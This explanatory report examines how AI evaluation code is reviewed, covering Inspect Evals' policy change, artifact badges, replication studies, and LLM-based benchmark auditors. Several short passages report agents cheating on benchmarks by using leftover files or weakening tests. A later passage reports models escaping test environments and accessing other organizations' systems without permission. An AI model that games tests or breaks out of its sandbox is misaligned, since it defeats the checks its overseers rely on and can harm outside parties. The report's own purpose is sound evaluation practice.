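Inspect Evals' requirements were heaviest in April 2026, just before the project dropped them. Its *Evaluation Checklist* required a summary of the code's quality, a report on whether the name, data and scoring fit what the evaluation claimed to measure, and an analysis of transcripts for every model tested. Contributors could limit the transcript analysis to 100 random samples per model. AI agents could do much of this work, but a human maintainer still reviewed the code and asked for fixes before accepting it.

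Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations on May 8, 2026, when it had more than 120. The maintainers explain in *About the Register* that full quality checks on every submission created unreasonable friction and did not scale, and that keeping so many evaluations in one package caused dependency conflicts. Authors now keep the code in their own repositories, and Inspect Evals lists it with a link to a specific commit.

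Inspect Evals now requires much less to list an evaluation than it once did to accept one. According to its user guide, a program confirms that the repository is public and the commit exists. An AI model then checks that the code defines the claimed tasks, that the description is accurate and that nothing looks dangerous to run. The old guidelines on scoring and validity are now voluntary, and nobody has to show that the scores match a reference. The maintainers plan to display which standards each evaluation meets, so that users can decide for themselves.

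A listing from after May 2026 therefore gives much less assurance about scores than an older one. The new system does have one advantage for reproduction. Users install each evaluation separately, so an update to one can no longer break another.

Changes to the older evaluations still go through review. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* requires unit tests for any change to non-trivial logic and a manual run on a few samples. A person must also review and test any AI-written code before submitting it. The guide warns contributors that reviewers cannot find every problem.

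The maintainers were short of time well before the change. In Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, a funding request from autumn 2025, they estimated that they needed at least 68 hours of engineers' time to meet their response targets four times out of five, but expected to have fewer than 45. The main target was a first reply to proposed changes and bug reports within three days. Both figures seem to be weekly, because 45 hours matches the 1.2 full-time staff they could afford.

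The extra money would have brought the three-month budget to £90,000 for a collection of just over 90 evaluations, or about £1,000 each. That would have covered bug fixes, management and improvements as well as review.

The request also summarizes complaints from eight staff at UK AISI and CAISI. Users did not fully trust the implementations and ran their own checks, which duplicated effort. They reported crashes and silent failures, such as badly configured tools and undetected cheating. The request may emphasize these problems because it seeks funding, but the faults got past unit tests, paired checking and log reading.

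### Badges and certificates

Computing conferences review code through artifact evaluation. Authors submit the code, data and instructions behind a paper (its "artifacts"), usually by choice, and volunteers try to use them. Heye and colleagues explain that the volunteers can award badges for code that is available, that runs or that produces the claimed results. ACM, a professional society for computing whose badges many conferences use, awards separate badges for these levels, so readers need to know which badge a paper received to interpret it.

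In the CODECHECK scheme (Nüst and Eglen, 2021), authors supply their code and data, along with a list of the figures, tables or numbers that the code should produce. A named person who did not write the code runs it, compares the outputs with the paper and publishes a certificate that records what they ran, what matched and what went wrong. The checker does not have to find the cause of a problem or fix it.

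| Mark | What it certifies | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ACM "Artifacts Available" | The materials are in a public archive | The code may not run |
| ACM "Artifacts Evaluated" | The materials are documented, complete and usable | The output may differ from the paper |
| ACM "Results Reproduced" | Another team got the main results with the authors' materials | The code may contain the same mistake that produced the published result |
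| CODECHECK certificate | One named person ran the code once and compared the listed outputs | The same |
| Inspect Evals, before May 2026 | Reviewers accepted the code, and its scores were close to the reference or someone had looked into the gap | Small faults, rare faults and bugs copied from the original |
| Inspect Evals, listing since May 2026 | A fixed version of the code exists and fits its description | The scores may be wrong |

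In 2020 Eglen issued a CODECHECK certificate for the simulation behind an influential COVID-19 report from Imperial College London. Programmers had harshly criticized the quality of the code. Eglen confirmed that it reproduced the report's main results, but this did not establish whether the simulation was a good model of an epidemic. METR's script could have received an equally positive certificate before the correction, because it did produce the published time horizons.

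Heye and colleagues argue that artifact evaluation often misses flaws in a study's design because it concentrates on rerunning the code. In one of their examples, the test set for an attack detector contains far more attacks than a real network would, which makes the detector appear to perform better than it does.

### What reruns found in economics and political science

The largest recent check of analysis scripts comes from the social sciences. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur et al., 2026) covers 110 papers that 12 leading journals published in 2022 and 2023. All 12 require authors to share their data and code, and most employ a data editor who reruns the code before publication.

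The Institute for Replication, which organized the project, recruited some teams directly. Others formed at one-day "replication games", where three to five researchers from the same field worked on a paper they had usually picked from a short list about three weeks earlier. Each team reran the original code and could then look for errors and try other reasonable analyses, such as excluding outliers or adjusting for different background factors.

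The teams reproduced more than 85% of the published claims. They fixed broken file paths and missing packages without counting them as failures, so this test is more lenient than checking whether code runs unchanged. Brodeur et al. warn that the rate may be an optimistic upper bound, because the journals enforce their sharing rules. Saunders, in *Half the Building Is Still Standing (Or, On Nature's SocSci Replication Piece)*, compares this rate with 53.6% for papers from 2009 to 2018 in another project, SCORE. The two projects drew on different papers from different years, so better sharing may not explain all of the rise.

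A reviewer who only reruns a paper's code can miss errors, because code with errors can still reproduce the published results. Marginal Revolution's *350+ coauthors study reproducibility in economics* (2024) reprints the abstract of the project's 2024 working paper, which reports coding errors in about 25% of studies, some with several. This excludes minor problems such as missing packages and broken paths. If the 85% that reproduced and the 25% with coding errors are both shares of papers, then at least one paper in ten reproduced correctly despite containing coding errors, even if every paper that failed to reproduce had them too.

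When the teams changed the analysis, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant and kept their direction. Only three papers lost all their significant results. These figures mostly measure how much results depend on choices that researchers could reasonably have made differently, as with METR's choice of curve. They do not show how many conclusions the coding errors overturned.

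The 25% figure does not apply directly to AI safety research. These papers had already passed peer review at leading journals, and a data editor had often rerun the code, while much evaluation code gets neither check. AI evaluations also have more parts that can go wrong, because a harness and a scorer produce their data. The rate in safety research is probably higher, but this is a guess.

Who does the review also matters. Teams with more coding experience found that fewer results held up, and Brodeur et al. think experienced people are better at spotting weak results. Most teams chose their own paper, so experienced teams may also have picked weaker ones. If Brodeur et al. are right, the project missed problems that more experienced reviewers would have found.

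### How many faults a reader finds

Software engineers have measured this more directly, by giving people code with known faults. Hatton, in *Testing the Value of Checklists in Code Inspections* (2008), analyzed more than 300 inspections by professional engineers. One engineer found about 53% of the faults on average, and two working together found about 76%. Checklists made no significant difference. The fastest engineers found faults at ten times the rate of the slowest.

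The result for pairs is close to the 78% of faults that two readers would find together if each independently missed 47%, since both would miss 0.47 × 0.47, or 22%. This supports the paired checking at Inspect Evals, though each additional reader would find fewer new faults. The calculation assumes that different people miss different faults. That may be true of ordinary programming slips, but the penalty in METR's script looked like normal statistical practice, and several readers could have accepted it for the same reason.

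Most of what code reviewers report has no effect on results. Mäntylä and Lassenius, in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (2009), classified 759 defects from reviews of industrial and student code. About 75% did not affect the program's visible behavior but made the code harder to understand and change, through problems such as unclear names and poor structure. Fixing these is worthwhile in a harness that people will maintain for years. For a script written for one paper, a review with twenty comments might contain only five that could change a number.

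Ordinary peer review does not replace code review, because referees judge the paper and seldom work through the code. For the Hindustan Times article *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?*, the verification company Refine examined 100 randomly chosen papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in 2026. Refine used AI models, and a person reviewed the serious errors. One in ten papers still contained at least one grave error after peer review.

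### What review costs in hours

The deeper the check, the more time it takes:

| Project | What the reviewers did | Time |
|---|---|---|
| *Benchmark of Benchmarks* | Ran example scripts, with two testers | More than 220 hours, or about 9 for each repository with code |
| Olszewski and colleagues | Looked for code in 744 papers, ran it and compared results | More than eight person-years, or about 18 hours per paper |
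| Brodeur et al. | Reran the analysis, looked for errors and tried alternatives | 13 active days per team on average, or about 100 hours |

The last two conversions assume a 1,700-hour working year and an eight-hour working day. The standard deviation around the 13-day average is 24 days, so a few very long projects must have pulled the average up.

Reviewers of agent evaluations also have to read transcripts. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a study of 6,390 transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long. The study found refusals and faulty tools, which can make a model look less capable than it is. Reading every transcript at ten minutes each would take one person more than 1,000 hours, so human reviewers of large agent evaluations can read only a sample.

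A reviewer with one day would do best to spend most of it on the scorer and the analysis script. Installation faults usually stop the program, so the next user will find them anyway. The scorer is often short, as in StrongREJECT, so in a day a reviewer can read it, compare it with the paper and test it on a few dozen replies whose correct scores are known.

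## Review by language models

Language models can now do much of the reading in code review. An automated audit costs less than a dollar per task, so a team can check every task in a benchmark instead of a sample. These audits find faults that experts missed, but they also miss faults and report some that don't exist.

### How an automated audit works

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool called Auto Benchmark Audit. The user supplies only a benchmark's name and web address, and two AI agents audit the benchmark.

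The collector agent downloads the repository and the dataset. Some benchmarks have a folder of files for each task and others have a single table of questions and answers, so the collector writes and runs a script that produces a record in the same format for every task. Each record contains the instructions, the reference answer and the location of the tests.

The auditor agent then checks each task in a fresh session, so that its view of one task can't affect the next. In the main study, this agent was Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 4.7. It opens the files, compares them with a written rubric and puts each fault it finds into one of three categories:

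| Category | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The prompt leaves out or misstates something that the tests require | A task asks for a virtual machine that accepts outside keyboard input, but the test connects through one exact file path that the prompt never mentions |
| Environment | The files or software provided conflict with the prompt | The prompt says to inspect the version history with a program that isn't installed |
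| Evaluation | The scorer rejects correct answers, accepts wrong ones or uses a wrong reference answer | The answer key says that a fresco by Fra Angelico was made for a royal palace, when it was made for a convent |

The auditor grades severity by considering how five competent developers would do if given only the prompt. If most of them could reliably pass the tests, the task has no fault, however hard it is. A fault is minor if they could work out what the tests require with some effort. It is major if no amount of expertise would supply the missing information, or if the tests check the wrong thing. The auditor must cite the file behind each finding and suggest a fix, so that a person can check the finding without repeating the audit.

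Wang and colleagues audited eight benchmarks in two modes. In static mode, the auditor read only each task's own files. In trajectory mode, it also read recorded runs and the output of the tests. The share of tasks found to have a major fault was 8.5 percentage points higher in trajectory mode, and static mode caught only 53% of the major faults that trajectory mode found. Recorded runs can show, for example, that a website a task depends on has changed.

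An auditor that sees failed runs might wrongly attribute the failures to the benchmark. To check for this bias, Wang and colleagues separated the tasks that agents had passed from those they had failed. On most of the eight benchmarks, trajectory mode flagged passed tasks about as often as static mode did, or more often, so this bias doesn't seem to explain all of trajectory mode's extra findings.

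### What the audit reported for 168 benchmarks

The main study used static mode on 34,285 tasks. The benchmarks came from AI companies' announcements of new models and from the 2025 edition of NeurIPS, a large AI conference. The auditor reported at least one major fault in 25.7% of tasks, and only minor faults in another 15.1%. Rates varied widely by subject:

| Domain | Benchmarks | Tasks | Tasks with a major finding |
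|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 22 | 3,900 | 42.2% |
| Medicine | 17 | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Agents and tool use | 23 | 3,337 | 20.6% |
| Coding | 24 | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Mathematics | 14 | 3,060 | 13.2% |
| All nine domains | 168 | 34,285 | 25.7% |

Evaluation faults were the largest category in safety and alignment, at 51% of the findings. In mathematics, 65% of the major faults were in the instructions. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to safety benchmarks' frequent use of judge models and complicated scoring rubrics, which mathematics benchmarks rarely need.

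The median safety benchmark has major findings in 27% of its tasks, which is well below the overall 42.2% and close to the average for all domains. According to the study's list of benchmarks, seven of the 22 account for about three quarters of the flagged tasks, and the rate for the other 15 is about 19%.

Some of the seven are not tests of a model's safety in the usual sense. BenchmarkCards collects documentation about other benchmarks, and PrefCleanBench compares ways of cleaning training data. The auditor flagged 312 of their 316 "tasks", as expected when a rubric written for test questions is applied to other kinds of entries. Leaving out these two benchmarks lowers the rate for safety and alignment to about 37%.

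The rubric can also give wrong results on real safety tests. It counts a requirement that the prompt doesn't mention as a fault, but when a test checks whether a model will lie, the prompt can't mention that honesty is being tested.

### How many of the findings are real

Precision is the share of reported faults that are real, and recall is the share of real faults that the tool reports. To measure precision, Wang and colleagues had people review a sample of findings:

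| Findings reviewed | Number | Reviewer fully agreed | Agreed at least partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major, static mode, 12 benchmarks | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Minor, static mode, 12 benchmarks | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Major, trajectory mode, SWE-bench Verified | 25 | 92% | 96% |

The 73% figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points because it comes from only 56 findings. None of the 12 benchmarks belongs to the safety domain, so the review does not show how many of the safety findings are real.

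The human reviewers' verdicts are also open to question. One task asked for official sources on a list of AI models, but for Stable Diffusion 1.5 the scorer accepted only a link to a user's personal copy. The auditor called this a major fault. That complaint seems reasonable, but a human reviewer disagreed, and the paper doesn't explain why.

Recall is harder to measure because it requires a list of faults from another source. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed fixes to 22 tasks, and Wang and colleagues extracted 21 faults from those fixes. In trajectory mode, the tool found 14 exactly (67%) and another three in part. One of the four it missed was a set of leftover files that let agents cheat, a kind of fault that inflates scores.

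The tool reported 24 faults on the tasks that the maintainers had fixed, and 14 of these exactly matched the list of known faults, a precision of 58%. If those matches are correct, 58% is a lower bound, because the list is incomplete and some of the other ten findings may also be real. Wang and colleagues also reviewed 11 findings on seven tasks that the maintainers had not touched, and judged eight correct and one partly correct.

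The tool's recall on an incomplete list of faults isn't a lower bound on its recall for all faults. If maintainers and language models tend to find the same obvious faults, the tool's overall recall could be well below 67%.

### What the raw percentages can support

A share of flagged tasks is not a share of faulty tasks, but precision and recall allow a rough conversion:

share of faulty tasks = share flagged × precision / recall

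The tool's exact recall on three benchmarks with known faults ranged from 62.5% to 83.3%. Multiplying the share of tasks flagged (25.7%) by the precision (73%) and dividing by recall gives an estimated 23% to 30% of tasks with faults, so the false alarms and missed faults roughly cancel out. This estimate is rough because it treats each finding as a separate task and applies precision and recall from a few prominent benchmarks to 168 benchmarks. The data support the claim that faulty tasks are common, but they don't justify throwing out any particular task without inspecting it.

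The percentage also depends on which faults the auditor counts as major rather than minor. On SWE-bench Pro, the tool found major faults in 85 of 731 tasks (12%), far below the 27% to 34% that OpenAI's audit classed as broken. Adding the 142 tasks with only minor faults brings the share to 31%.

Results from different domains are directly comparable only if the tool is equally accurate in each. The gap between 42% in safety and 13% in mathematics is wide enough that safety benchmarks probably have more faults, but some of the gap could come from a higher rate of false alarms in safety.

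Wang and colleagues also recalculated leaderboards without the flagged tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose from 79.2% to 84.1% when they removed tasks with major findings, and to 90.8% when they also removed those with minor findings. If the tool tends to flag hard tasks, removing them would raise every score even if many of the flags were wrong.

Removing the flagged tasks moved one system up eight places and another down eight, but their original scores were only two points apart, so removing tasks at random could also have reordered them. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could exclude flagged tasks selectively to inflate a score. They published the evidence for each of their findings so that others can dispute them.

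### Checking a task's files against each other

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler tool called BenchGuard. It puts a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and environment settings into a single request and asks a language model to find contradictions among them, which someone reading each file separately may miss.

Tu and colleagues first tried BenchGuard on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data analysis tasks. The benchmark's creators and nine subject experts had already reviewed it several times, but BenchGuard revealed 12 more faults, all of which the creators confirmed. In one task, the instructions named one data file but the reference solution read another. Another task required drugs to be written in SMILES, a text notation for molecules, but the scorer checked for names such as "Foscarnet".

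The best single model found 10 of these 12 faults (83.3%), but this figure may overstate its recall. The 12 are only the faults that the auditing process found, so the total excludes any fault that every model missed.

A fairer test used 50 tasks from BixBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Independent experts had revised 17 of the tasks, and Tu and colleagues split these revisions into 24 separate faults. They ran BenchGuard with five models:

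| Rule for accepting a finding | Known faults found, of 24 |
|---|---|
| Any of the five models reports it | 20 (83.3%) |
| At least two models report it | 15 (62.5%) |
| At least three models report it | 11 (45.8%) |
| The best single model reports it | 13 (54.2%) |

The 83.3% comes from pooling the findings of five models. Together they reported 383 findings for 50 tasks, or almost eight per task, with many duplicates. Another language model judged whether each finding matched a known fault, which gave a total of 20 known faults found. Using two other judge models gave totals of 19 and 17.

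Of the 24 faults, 21 were missing or unclear details in the instructions, and the other three were errors in the reference solutions or answers. None was in a scoring script, so the 83.3% is weak evidence of how well BenchGuard reviews such scripts.

BenchGuard also found possible faults that the experts had not marked. One reference solution dropped two samples, a step the instructions did not mention, and all five models flagged it. A paper that leaves timeouts out of its totals without saying so has a similar problem. In another case, a scorer removed a minus sign before comparing answers.

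Wang and colleagues ran Auto Benchmark Audit on the same tasks, using the same model as BenchGuard's best single run:

| | Auto Benchmark Audit | BenchGuard |
|---|---|---|
| BixBench, faults found exactly | 15 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| BixBench, findings that match exactly | 50% | 39% |
| ScienceAgentBench, faults found exactly | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

A difference of two faults is too small to show that one tool is better. Both are cheap. Auto Benchmark Audit averages about $0.60 per task, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500 tasks. Running all five BenchGuard models on the 50 BixBench tasks cost $14.38, about $0.29 per task, and took under 12 minutes.

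Neither tool was built to review analysis scripts, so neither would have examined the penalty in METR's code. The nearest evidence comes from finance, where *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents audit the code used to reanalyze published papers. In the first round, the auditor found that the code for 49 papers had errors that made the estimates unreliable and had to be fixed. After the last round, 108 serious findings about the code for 69 papers remained unresolved, though only 14 could change an estimate.

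### Planted errors and the 99% figure

Researchers can avoid the problem of incomplete lists by planting errors themselves, because they then know exactly what a reviewer should find. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, used this approach for research papers that evaluate government policies. Their project had generated 1,000 such papers with AI, too many to check by hand. They wrote a catalog of errors called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects) and measured how many each model detected:

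| Date | Recall of the best models |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 | About 30% |
| February 2026 | About 83% |
| July 2026 | 99% |

The cost fell too. The cheapest way to reach 50% recall became about 90 times cheaper in a year.

The 99% is the recall of one model, Codex 5.6 Sol, on papers with a single error each. Recall falls when a paper contains several. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also measured precision, with an expert judging the findings, but only for an older model, Codex 5.5, so the 99% has no matching precision figure. Recall means little without precision, because a reviewer could get perfect recall by listing every error in the catalog for every paper.

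Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, partly because a planted error often contradicts the rest of the paper. The mistake in METR's script, by contrast, had shaped the published figures, so the script and the figures agreed. Natural errors have also survived the author's own checks, which remove many of the obvious ones. And people can plant only the kinds of error they think of.

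Whether a language model catches a planted error depends heavily on how well the error is hidden. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 357 errors of varying severity in astrophysics and machine learning papers. Detection generally rose as the errors became more blatant. Three of the strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors, while two models specially trained to review machine learning papers caught less than 3% of all errors.

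Real errors appear to be harder to find. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested AI reviewers on mathematics papers with errors that their authors had later corrected. Even after eight runs on each paper, the reviewers missed roughly 40% of the known errors. They also reported several problems per paper that matched no known error. The study used different models from CRED and covered a different field, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the use of real errors alone.

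A model's recall also depends on the mix of errors. Suppose a model catches 95% of wrong formulas and 20% of undisclosed exclusions. If researchers plant equal numbers of each, its recall is 57.5%. If real papers have four undisclosed exclusions for every wrong formula, its recall on them is 35%. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, points out that nobody knows the mix in real papers.

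### The cost of false alarms

A tool's precision depends partly on how many faults there are to find. Suppose an auditor catches 80% of faulty tasks and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Its precision on a benchmark of 1,000 tasks would be:

| Faulty tasks | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 240 | 70 | 77% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |

Tu and colleagues calculated BenchGuard's match rates only on tasks with known faults, so a team that runs it on a carefully maintained benchmark, where fewer tasks have faults, should expect a much larger share of false alarms.

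Many false alarms occur because the model flags suspicious code without taking into account what makes it harmless. For example, a scorer might appear to ignore timeouts when another file already handles them. AWS built a security benchmark around this problem, using code that looks dangerous but is protected elsewhere. Help Net Security's *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* (2026) reports that the 12 models tested struggled with false positives. AWS had removed the samples that were easy for models, so ordinary code should cause fewer false positives.

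Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, found that OpenAI's code reviewer had better recall and precision when it could search the whole repository and run the code. They tuned it to report fewer but more reliable findings, because programmers stop reading comments from a reviewer that is often wrong.

Having to check reports can also overwhelm the code's maintainers. On October 1, 2026, Google paused most new submissions to a program that pays outsiders for finding security flaws in its open-source software. According to Observer's *The A.I. Risk Nobody Audits* (2026), the company cited a surge of automated reports, most of them invalid. Maintainers of a public benchmark could face the same problem if every user ran an auditor and posted the raw results.

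### Faults that author and reviewer share

A language model may have written the code that another language model reviews. If both models tend to count timeouts as refusals, the reviewer will approve that rule without comment. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes using one AI system to attack another's proofs in economic theory, warns that an error both systems share would go undetected.

The BixBench results suggest that models share blind spots. Each of the five models found between 33% and 54% of the 24 known faults. If their misses had been independent, they would together have been expected to find almost 23, but they found 20. The sample is small, and some faults are hard for any reader. Still, running five models catches fewer faults than multiplying their miss rates would predict.

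Using models from different companies probably helps. *TensorBench* (2026), a coding benchmark, uses two models as judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, to examine every run for signs of cheating. It has a special rule for agents that use the same model as one of the judges. It also asks the judges narrow questions, such as whether the agent weakened an existing test, which they can answer without being able to solve the task.

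Running the code on cases with known answers is a stronger safeguard, but only if someone works out those answers independently. If the model that wrote the scorer also writes the expected answers, it can make the same mistake in both.

### What people still have to decide

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that models' confidence scores are too unreliable to identify findings that need no human check. Tu and colleagues warn that BenchGuard's confidence scores are not true probabilities.

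Sorting findings can be quick. Tu and colleagues took under an hour, about 13 seconds per finding, to go through the 272 BixBench findings that had not matched a known fault. They dismissed most as generic complaints, defensible scientific choices or minor requests for clarification. Twenty-four looked like strong contradictions and involved problems in five tasks, which the researchers checked by hand. They still call these possible faults because the benchmark's authors have not confirmed them.

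Repairs need more care than sorting, because changing a scorer changes what the benchmark measures. If the instructions ask for SMILES and the scorer expects drug names, either could be changed, but the resulting tasks would test different skills. Tu and colleagues therefore recommend that a person approve each repair. After corrections to ScienceAgentBench, the reported scores changed by between −1.9 and +2.0 points.

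Newer tools examine parts of an evaluation that a task-by-task audit can miss. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) audits the environments in which agents use tools, and *TestJack* (2026) audits coding benchmarks for agents. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) examines the scoring function and its connection to the harness. It separately checks whether the saved records of a run support the reported score and whether each tool works as documented. A benchmark can pass any one of these three checks and fail the other two, so a claim that "an AI audit found no problems" needs to name the files and records it covered.

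## Should code review be a standard part of reporting?

An automated audit can now cost less than a dollar per task, so conferences, regulators and AI companies could reasonably expect every author to have evaluation code checked. Their current rules mostly don't require this. They would also have to decide what counts as a review, which could range from a one-line statement to a confidential inspection by an outside auditor.

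### Five possible requirements

In the earlier jailbreak example, the paper claims to exclude timeouts, but the script counts them as refusals and prints 15.0%. Each possible requirement would affect that figure differently:

| Requirement | What the authors must do | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Report whether anyone else reviewed the code, and how | Readers learn that nobody has checked the 15.0% |
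| Release | Publish the code | Anyone can find the rule for timeouts, but nobody has to look |
| Independent rerun | Have someone else run the code and compare the results | The rerun gives 15.0% again |
| Line-by-line review | Have someone else read the scorer and the analysis script | The reviewer finds the rule and sees that it contradicts the paper |
| Confidential outside review | Show an auditor the code, prompts and logs that the public cannot see | The auditor can find the rule and check the judge's verdicts, but readers have to trust the auditor |

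Confidential review is the strongest of the five only if the auditor reads the code. An outsider with access to everything might just rerun the script and get the same 15.0%. A rule must therefore specify how thorough the review should be as well as who does it.

The statement is the weakest requirement, but it could still change behavior. Few authors would want to print "nobody outside the team has checked this code" next to a claim about safety, and the easiest way to avoid that is to find a reviewer.

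### What conferences check

NeurIPS has a separate track for papers on evaluations and datasets. Its 2026 call for papers requires authors to submit their code with the paper if their main contribution is a reusable program, such as a benchmark suite or an evaluation environment (NeurIPS, 2026). The code must be documented and executable, and the organizers can reject a paper without review if it is not. Other papers may omit the code if the text gives enough detail for reviewers to judge the claims.

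The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines instruct reviewers to verify that the link works and that the code is executable, anonymous and sufficiently documented. They do not instruct reviewers to read the scorer line by line or compare its output with the paper. The call makes code mandatory for a benchmark suite, but the checklist for benchmark papers in the guidelines only "strongly" encourages it and has reviewers assess the authors' reasons if it is missing.

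Reviewers in this track are not allowed to use language models at all, partly because submissions are confidential. They therefore can't check the code with an automated audit, which would be the easiest way, but authors can still run one before they submit.

Some conferences review a paper's code after accepting the paper. At MLSys, a machine learning systems conference, a separate committee assesses how well the submitted code supports the paper and decides whether to award ACM's badges. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (Chen, 2026) criticizes this order because the code then plays no part in the decision to publish.

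### What regulators and reporting standards ask for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to that chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is sound for the test as it was run, and external validity means the result carries over to real use.

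An evaluation with a broken scorer would not be internally valid, so a company presumably needs to check its scoring code in some way to meet the first requirement. Reproducibility alone would not be enough, as the METR correction shows.

The same appendix requires companies to have independent external evaluators test their models. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, a company is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. An external evaluation may not include a review of the company's code, because the evaluators may bring their own software and never see the company's, in which case their code needs checking too. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying legal obligations since August 2, 2026, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*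 (2025), from artificialintelligenceact.eu.

In the United States, NIST released voluntary draft guidance on benchmark evaluations in January 2026, written for the technical staff who run them. The International Network's guidance builds on NIST's and gives three rules for writing evaluation code: label each version, divide the code into interchangeable modules, and document what the code measures and its known limitations. The Network notes that documentation helps with quality assurance and external review, but its rules for code do not include review by a second person.

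*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, has a checklist of 28 questions, and none is about code review. The two closest questions are whether the report describes quality control for the grading criteria and whether the developer compared an automatic grader with human graders or other automatic ones. These would help expose an unreliable automatic grader, but not a wrong denominator in an analysis script. STREAM is meant to evolve, so adding a question about code review would be a small change.

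### Audit cards

The audit card, proposed in *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), is the closest proposal to a required statement on review. It describes the circumstances of an evaluation, either in a separate document or as part of a model report. It covers six topics, and evaluators are asked to justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limitations throughout.

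Staufer and colleagues based the six topics on 25 earlier papers and refined them in interviews with ten experts. They then scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier models, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and outside testers. A topic got 0 if the report left it out, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information:

| Topic | Average score | Reports with no information |
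|---|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 | 0 of 20 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 | 0 of 20 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 | 2 of 20 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 | 8 of 20 |
| Access to the model, time and money | 0.35 | 13 of 20 |
| How the developer chose and paid them | 0.15 | 17 of 20 |

The fairly good average score for review doesn't mean that anyone reviewed the methods, let alone the code, in 18 of the 20 cases. The score also covers contact details, summaries for non-experts and definitions of terms. The researchers scored only how openly a report described its process, so a report that admitted it had no review and justified this would get a 2.

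Missing information about payment and access matters especially for confidential reviews, because readers who can't see the code have to judge the reviewer instead. Most of these reports gave them little information for doing so. Reporting also varied within a single company. Four Google DeepMind documents had overall averages between 0.56 and 1.44, so a standard form might help even developers that sometimes report well.

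### The audits that six US companies have promised

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, but the published terms don't mention evaluation code. The companies made the commitment in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page agreement signed on September 29. The auditors will assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

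Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* points out that the accord creates no new legal requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method.

The December deadline is for hiring an auditor, and the audit itself can finish later. The companies' minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to a White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Some auditors may therefore start work before those standards exist.

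Whether they examine evaluation code will depend on how they interpret "monitoring". Suppose a company adds extra safeguards whenever a model scores above 20% on a test of hacking ability. If the scorer wrongly rejects correct solutions, the company may never add the safeguards. An auditor could find this error by testing the scorer on known cases, but not by reading the company's procedures and confirming that staff followed them. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and they could still settle the question at those meetings.

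Another reason for the auditors to read this code is that it includes the settings that should confine a model during a test. The accord commits the companies to preventing unintended access. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed that models got out of their test environments.

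### The case for a requirement

The main argument for making code review standard is that even a careful reader of a paper often can't detect faults in its evaluation code. Chen argues that the code holds the decisive evidence for many computational claims, while the paper is the authors' own account of that evidence, and reviewers rarely have time to look beyond the paper.

The authors' incentives make this worse. Staufer and colleagues warn that developers have an interest in favorable audits. That interest can affect which bugs get fixed even if everyone is honest. A team that expects its new safeguard to work will probably search for a bug if the attack success rate comes out at 40%, but may accept 4% without checking. Errors in the authors' favor would then survive more often than other errors. An outside reviewer with no preferred result is more likely to check the code in both cases.

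Authors also gain little from writing careful code. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* found no significant link between citations and measures of code quality, and most of the time that careful code saves is other people's. Suppose 50 teams adopt a benchmark and each spends two hours making it run. The benchmark's authors could have prevented much of those 100 hours of work with a day or two of their own, but they would have received little of the benefit. If the fault is in the scorer, the teams may not notice it at all.

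The NeurIPS track welcomes papers that audit or stress-test existing evaluations, which rewards people who find faults in published work but not authors who prevent them. A code review requirement would give authors a reason to look for faults before publishing.

Scoring errors matter most when a score informs a decision about releasing a model. STREAM argues that governments and outside experts need well-documented evaluations to avoid being too cautious or not cautious enough. A scorer that wrongly counts refusals as successful attacks could delay the release of a safe model, and one that counts successful attacks as refusals could contribute to the release of a dangerous model.

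### Cost and delay

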